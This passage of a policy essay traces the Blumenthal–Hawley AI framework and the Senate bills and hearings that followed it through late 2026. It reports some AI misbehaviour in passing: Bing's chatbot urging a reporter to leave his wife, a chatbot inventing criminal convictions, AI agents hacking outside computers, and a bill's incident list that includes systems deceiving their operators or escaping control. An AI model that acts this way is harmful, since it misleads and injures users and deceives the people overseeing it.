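Hawley also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Techdirt, which strongly opposed the bill, asked what law Microsoft had broken. This is a fair point against the bill, since removing an immunity doesn't create a right to sue. The framework goes further than the bill by asking for a private right of action.

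Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the committee had not debated the bill or heard testimony on it, and "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on AI companies would hurt the United States in its race with China. Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favored letting people sue big technology companies. Cruz answered that he still did, in a more targeted way. The bill never passed, and BillTrack50's *US S1993* (2023) lists it as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

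### Hartzog's case against half measures

At the hearing on September 12, 2023, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued that liability mattered more than most of the other tools discussed. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary but said that companies turn them into box-checking exercises, and that a checklist is "no substitute for meaningful liability when AI systems harm the public". He made a similar argument about transparency, ethical principles and efforts to reduce bias. He argued that a system that works equally well on everyone may only be a more effective tool for dominating people.

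Senator Hirono said she was not sure what avoiding half measures would mean for something as widespread as AI. Hartzog later defined a half measure as a step that is necessary but not sufficient, and that leads lawmakers to think they have done enough when companies' financial incentives have not changed. He wanted courts to hold companies liable for defective design, as they do with other products, and Congress to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. He also wanted outright bans on emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring.

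Smith and Blumenthal both told Hartzog that they agreed with him about half measures, although the framework they were defending contains several of the measures he had just described that way. Hartzog and the framework differ most clearly over facial recognition. The framework would license the companies that develop it, while Hartzog told Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that there is "no world" in which it is safe and that Congress should prohibit it. The framework's prohibitions cover abuses such as deepfakes and would not ban any type of AI system. Senator Kennedy doubted that Congress could write even a comprehensive regulatory bill. He said it was "not nearly ready" to write one that looked deliberately designed, and he expected small steps instead.

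### Transparency, watermarks and elections

Developers would have to disclose "essential information" about a model to users and to the companies that build products with it. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate the model. NVIDIA already did some of this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Dally said the company published cards describing where a model came from and what data it was trained on.

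The effect of this requirement would depend on how much information counts as "essential." A developer might describe its training data as "public web pages" or list every source, and only the list would help a newspaper learn whether its articles had been used. At the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, raised the issue of payment for such material. Smith supported letting local news organizations negotiate collectively, and Dally said that photographers were paid for the Getty Images pictures used to train NVIDIA's image model. The framework would give creators some information about training data but no right to payment.

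Kennedy asked the witnesses whether people should know when content comes from "a robot", and all three said yes with some reservations. Smith made an exception for writing, because someone who uses AI for a first draft can make the text their own. Kennedy also wanted people to know who owns the robot, and had a bill with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would require it. Smith generally agreed but pointed out that the Federalist Papers appeared under a pseudonym. The framework avoids that problem because it does not require companies to disclose who is behind a message.

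The framework calls for watermarks or other technical disclosures for deepfakes. Dally described two complementary methods. A watermark identifies synthetic material, while a provenance system has the camera or audio recorder sign a genuine recording so that others can check it later. Provenance helps because a forger who controls the software can leave out the watermark. But provenance alone can't identify fakes, because many genuine recordings are unsigned.

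On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Klobuchar said it was aimed at fraudulent material that impersonates candidates. She already had a separate bill that would require a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads.

Dally opposed a ban because AI-generated content is speech, and he preferred disclosure. Smith imagined someone using AI to change the words in a real video of a presidential candidate. He was nervous about companies taking the video down and acting as censors, so he favored relabeling it. Hartzog was also wary of broad bans on political speech, but he supported firm rules against deceptive ads and thought disclosure alone would be a half measure.

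Blumenthal acknowledged the First Amendment problem but said the amendment did not protect the Russian, Chinese or Saudi governments when they interfered in American elections. He also worried that a correct label would do little good if it arrived days later, because campaigns move in minutes and hours. He called the Federal Election Commission "a lot less than fully effective" at enforcing campaign rules.

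The section's last proposal is for the oversight body to run a public database with information about models and reports of serious incidents. The accountant might learn from it that the same chatbot had invented convictions for other people. This could help her show that the company knew about the problem, but she would still need a right to sue.

### Automated decisions, personal data and children

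Companies that use AI in "high-risk or consequential situations" would have to tell people when it is making decisions about them, especially unfavorable ones. The grammar of the clause on human review gives the right to a review to the companies, but the senators presumably meant to give it to the person affected. If a bank's AI turned down a mortgage application, the bank would have to tell the applicant that AI had made the decision, and she could ask for a person to review it.

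The framework does not require a bank to explain its reasons for a decision made with AI or to let a human reviewer overturn it. A reviewer who sees only the model's score will probably confirm the decision. Microsoft president Brad Smith's own idea of a safety brake was a kind of circuit breaker for AI that controls a power grid or water supply.

The framework would also give consumers "control" over how AI systems use their personal data. This could mean letting people see, correct and delete the information a company holds about them, as Smith said Microsoft did. Deletion is harder once a company has trained a model on the data, and the framework does not address that case. According to Crowell, Hartzog's written testimony listed personal control among the measures that are ineffective in isolation. Hartzog preferred firm limits on what companies may do with the data, so that less would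 depend on each person's choices.

For children, the framework calls for "strict limits" on generative AI. When Hawley questioned Smith, the two disagreed about what those limits should be. Microsoft let children use Bing's chatbot from about age 13. Hawley asked Smith to raise the age and verify it, and then to commit to keeping out everyone under 18. Smith would not commit. He described a South Korean plan for digital textbooks with AI tutors, and said he did not want to stop an eighth grader from getting help with algebra.

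Hawley brought up the Bing conversation with the reporter and asked what the chatbot might say to a 13-year-old. Smith answered that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. Hawley took this to mean that the company would learn from its failures with children, and told him, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig."

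A tutor limited to algebra is a different product from an open-ended chatbot, and a single age limit would treat them alike. But Smith's quick fix came after the conversation had happened, and a child might not report a bad conversation to anyone. Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the issue in 2025 with the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors.

### Export controls and the chokepoint dispute

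The export section is a single sentence. It covers advanced models, hardware, "related equipment" and "other technologies". It names China and Russia but does not specify who would decide which other countries count as adversaries or gross violators of human rights.

The Biden administration had already moved in October 2022 to block sales to China of some high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. Blumenthal called these controls a first step and compared the framework's approach to nuclear policy, in which the United States restricts certain "chokepoint technologies" that a weapons program needs.

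Dally rejected the comparison. He had told the subcommittee in his opening statement that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". He said other companies in the United States, Asia and Europe made chips that could run AI, and buyers who could not get American chips would buy foreign ones. Software engineers would then write programs for the foreign chips, and the lead in AI as a whole might move abroad.

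Smith replied mainly on moral grounds. He said that a company or a country needs clear principles about how others use its technology, and that he did not want to look back on having done something bad because "somebody else would have". He considered preventing abuse the best reason to lose business. Hartzog agreed and added that the United States should not want to win a race to violate human rights.

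That does not answer Dally's factual claim, but Smith had made a more relevant argument a few minutes earlier, that the United States led in AI chips, cloud computing and foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products depend) and that export policy should tie the three together. The government might let NVIDIA sell chips to a country it had some doubts about if the chips went to a secure data center run by a trusted company, which would have to know its customers and forbid certain uses. Dally acknowledged that American products might be the most efficient and easiest to use, so restrictions could slow a rival and raise its costs even if they could not stop it. How long that would last depends on how quickly foreign suppliers catch up, so Dally's warning was reasonable, though NVIDIA also had sales to protect.

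Models are harder to control than chips because anyone who has a model's file can copy it. Export controls can also miss rented computing, since a foreign customer can use a powerful computer in an American data center without importing anything. Blumenthal said cloud companies should have to know who their customers are, so that they do not lease a supercomputer to China's People's Liberation Army.

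Hawley wanted to go further than the framework, which would restrict the technology that American companies' research centers in China could share but does not ask the companies to leave. He pressed Smith to close Microsoft's centers in Beijing and Shanghai, arguing that the company could afford to leave China because, by Smith's own figure, the country accounted for only 1.5% of its revenue. Smith said that Microsoft limited what it offered there, and that American companies in China were better off keeping their data with Microsoft than with a Chinese provider.

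## What happened to the framework after 2023

The comprehensive bill that Blumenthal hoped to have ready by the end of 2023 never appeared. At a subcommittee hearing on September 17, 2024, he was still calling the framework a draft. He thanked Senator Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, for supporting its principles, but said he would not hold Durbin to supporting the bill "because the text is important". He said he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly" (transcript in Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). It had not been released when that Congress ended in January 2025.

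Neither senator seems to have publicly explained why the text never appeared, though both gave reasons why Congress was not passing AI laws in general. In April 2024, Hawley criticized Senate leaders for not sending AI bills to the floor, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024). Blumenthal blamed companies that say they favor regulation, "just not that regulation", and then send in lobbyists. Altman told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected Congress to pass a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. He thought the technology had moved too fast for lawmakers to know what to regulate.

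Hawley's complaint was fair about existing bills, such as the one on election deepfakes. But the framework was not a bill, and to draft one the senators would have had to choose a threshold, a standard of liability and where to place the oversight body. Any of those choices could have lost them some of their supporters.

### Rival plans and the 2024 hearing

Two other bipartisan groups of senators published outlines in the spring of 2024, but the Senate still had no comprehensive bill. In April, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework limited to extreme risks, namely that AI could help someone carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it would have required a license before release, but only for the most powerful models. In May, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues released a much broader roadmap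 that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense AI spending. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that Schumer's group left most of the bill-writing to committees.

Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office described the September 2024 hearing as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress (*Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Three of the four witnesses had worked at AI companies, and the fourth had served on OpenAI's board. William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The framework's license conditions do not mention security against theft.

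Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave an example of how company safeguards fail. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Toner recommended six measures, including outside audits, disclosure rules and clearer liability, but not licensing. Saunders praised the framework's oversight body and transparency rules, while David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, supported nearly all of it, including licenses.

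Senator Kennedy asked what good a license would do. Harris compared AI to law and medicine, where someone who breaks the profession's code can lose the right to practice. The comparison depends on a power to revoke licenses, which the framework does not mention. Harris suggested a code under which AI systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice, but this was far too general for an official to apply to a particular model.

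The witnesses identified one clear omission from the framework, protection for whistleblowers. Saunders said OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and that those who refused would lose their equity. Toner pointed out that existing protections may not apply because little of what worries employees is illegal. Under the framework, companies would report their own incidents, so an employee who knew about an unreported one would have had no obvious place to report it.

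Harris also warned that lobbyists can weaken bills late in the process. In California, he had watched them persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a duty optional.

### Altman's change of position

Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Altman's first recommendation in 2023 had been an agency to license powerful models, but he now called mandatory vetting before release "disastrous".

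Accounts differ on what Altman was rejecting. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, describes proposals that developers vet their own systems, while Giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes a requirement for government approval. Altman had asked for both in 2023, so he reversed his position under either account. He was also unenthusiastic about standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that does not regulate companies. "I don't think we need it," he said, though he added that the standards could help. Lima-Strong also lists Microsoft's Brad Smith among the executives who urged a hands-off approach, although Smith had previously called licensing indispensable for some uses.

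In 2023, Altman had said that licenses were for models approaching human-level ability, not for those already on sale. Two years of progress should have strengthened the case for licensing. But a new administration opposed regulation, and OpenAI's business had grown. Altman told the committee that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a delayed release would cost the company much more than in 2023.

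Altman moved partway back toward supporting government oversight in 2026. Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, then to everyone after officials gave what the company called a green light. Altman said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). By September, the White House had a voluntary review system that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish the rules.

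This resembles the approval step in the 2023 framework, but without a statute or an independent body. A company can't easily tell what it has to do to pass, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally.

### The framework's parts as separate bills

After Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal stopped promising one large bill. Hawley told Punchbowl News after a hearing on AI training and copyright to expect "several pieces of bipartisan legislation" (*Hawley teases bipartisan AI bills*). None of the bills below had become law by early December 2026.

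| Proposal | Part of the framework | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Personal data, right to sue | Introduced July 2025 |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Licensing and oversight | Sent to the Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Liability | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Children | Approved by the Judiciary Committee, April 2026 |
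| Hawley's bill on AI agents | Liability | Announced September 2026 |

One of the framework's requests became law through a bill by two other senators, Cruz and Klobuchar. Their Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. The bills on election deepfakes stalled. Klobuchar said at the 2024 hearing that two had cleared the Rules Committee but that Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, was holding them up.

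### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It is the closest they have come to legislating the framework's licensing proposal. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. It defines these as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This protects developers from a sudden change of rules but makes the threshold slow to update.

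A company would come under the law as soon as it took steps toward a training run. It would have to take part in the program and, if the department asked, hand over the system's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. The text has no rules on how the department must protect this material, even though the weights would be extremely valuable to a thief.

No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deployment includes any release outside the company, whether through a paid service or as an open-source model, but not internal use. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

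The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov reported that it did. The department would test for dangers and send the developer a report. A company could apparently release a model that did badly on every test, as long as the company had participated and supplied the material. The department might argue that a company has not "participated" until testing is finished, which would let officials delay a release, but the bill doesn't define the word, and the framework had a similar gap.

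| | Framework's licensing part, 2023 | Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Systems above 10^26 training operations, whatever their use |
| Who is in charge | A new independent body | The Department of Energy |
| What a company needs | A license | Participation in the program |
| When duties begin | Not stated | With the first steps toward training |
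| Safety checks | The company's own testing; audits of applicants | Government tests, with outside assessments where feasible |
| Incidents | Companies must have a reporting program; no definition | A definition, but no duty to report |
| Penalty | None stated | At least $1 million a day |
| State attorneys general | Possible enforcers | No role |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Strong ones for staff | None |
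| Duration | Not stated | Seven years unless Congress renews it |

The bill is narrower than the framework because it covers facial recognition and other high-risk uses only if the system passes the computing threshold. It is much more specific about catastrophic risk, with a list of "adverse AI incidents" that includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts by a system to deceive its operators. Some of the definitions are too loose. For example, a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. This is less of a problem because the list guides testing and doesn't trigger penalties.

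Licensing appears in the bill only as a topic for a report. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the Energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licenses, and on whether to create a new agency. The secretary would update the plan every year. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control), including "potential nationalization", a more drastic step than any in the framework.

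Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quoted Hawley as calling the bill "pretty modest". The blog Chemical Facility Security News disagreed in *Review* (2025), arguing that the duty to supply information, backed by fines, amounted to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That prediction is reasonable, since the bill explicitly asks for a plan for permanent oversight. But the blog also noted that the bill provides no new money, and an unfunded program would struggle to test the most advanced models well, a problem Blumenthal had raised about new agencies in 2023.

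The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, said that if developers were right about what they were building, Congress needed to "get serious about federal oversight" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

The framework had come out of the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent this bill to the Commerce Committee. That was unlucky for the sponsors, because Cruz, who led Commerce, had blocked their Section 230 bill in 2023 and had his own plan for AI. His "sandbox" would let AI companies seek waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, as Roll Call reported in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

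### Personal data and product liability

The July 2025 bill would put the framework's vague promise of "control" over personal data into law. It would let people sue any company that used or sold their personal data or copyrighted works without "clear, affirmative consent", according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). When asking for consent, a company would have to name every third party that would get the data. Courts could order companies to stop, and victims could bring class actions.

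This restores the consent rule from Hawley's June 2023 principles, which the framework had weakened. The protection for copyrighted works goes beyond the framework. The consent requirement could disrupt AI developers more than the Risk Evaluation Act would, because they often train on data from millions of people without asking for their consent.

Hawley joined Durbin two months later on the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley's office quoted him comparing AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Woodrow Hartzog had urged much the same approach at the September 2023 hearing.

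### The GUARD Act and its critics

The GUARD Act has the clearest public link to the framework. Blumenthal told the Judiciary Committee that the bill had "directly resulted" from the work he and Hawley began in 2023, according to Blumenthal's office in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026.

The bill would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The bill would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly give minors access to chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide or violence. Parents whose children had died or come to harm after using chatbots had pressed Congress to act. One of the children was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself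 in February 2024 after spending hours a day with a chatbot.

Civil-liberties groups objected to the bill's methods. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that all users, including adults, would have to verify their age before using an AI companion, and repeatedly afterwards, with identity documents, biometric data or financial information. The bill defines a chatbot as any system whose answers are not "fully predetermined", which covers almost every modern AI product. Because fines could reach $100,000 per violation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected companies to "restrict access, limit features, or block minors entirely", including from homework help.

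The ban applies to companions, so it shouldn't cover a tutoring program that sticks to algebra. But a general-purpose chatbot can be both a tutor and a confidant, and its maker would have to decide which rules apply. Many companies would probably exclude minors. The privacy objection is harder to fix, because a company can't exclude children without checking the ages of adults.

### Export controls by late 2026

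The Commerce Department has issued rules that resemble the framework's export section without a new statute. It began limiting chip sales to China in October 2022 and has changed those limits several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a "diffusion rule" that extended controls to many more countries and to the weights of advanced models. Cruz attacked it at the May 2025 hearing as a threat to American sales abroad, and the Trump administration withdrew it that month.

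In 2026, however, the same administration used export controls on models in a way the framework had not described, with an effect much like suspending a license. The Commerce Department banned foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable them. Smillie reported that officials lifted the restrictions in late June, after weeks of talks in which the company added cybersecurity safeguards.

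A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, dealt with rented computing, which earlier controls had largely missed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Blumenthal had raised this problem in September 2023.

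### The fight over AI bills in autumn 2026

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, and companies disclosed that their AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) had hacked outside computers. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

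Hawley presented the bill as a way to formalize existing practice. He told Roll Call that the administration was doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). That was probably his best argument to fellow Republicans, since the bill would make permanent something their own president was already doing.

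Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also said that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. The Anthropic episode gives that claim some support, but the power depends on the president's judgment, and he or his successor could choose not to use it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would hand China the lead, although the Risk Evaluation Act would not impose one.

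Hawley had been moving away from his party for some time. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) noted in January that he had opposed Cruz's attempts to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into spending bills. Preemption of state laws was also a sticking point in the rival talks led by Cruz and Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators' draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The draft went further than the Risk Evaluation Act on blocking releases. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the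 federal standard was too weak.

Kennedy prepared a bill for an AI kill switch, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the competing proposals to advance. The Cruz–Klobuchar talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress.

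The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Also on September 29, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The next day, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. He was planning a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to both. At the hearing, Blumenthal again pressed for the Risk Evaluation Act.

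Hawley's plan specifies what a victim has to prove, which the framework had left open, but its standard of recklessness is demanding. A hospital shut down by an AI agent would have to show that the developer had ignored a serious risk, not just that it had been careless. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the hearing that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers could already support some cases. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). If Hawley's bill replaced state law instead of adding to it, some victims could be worse off.

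### What the new Congress changes

Every bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text under a new number, but it has to go through committee again, so the GUARD Act's 22–0 vote would no longer count. Hawley and Blumenthal will both still be in the Senate.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Athena Smith et al., 2026) says the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.
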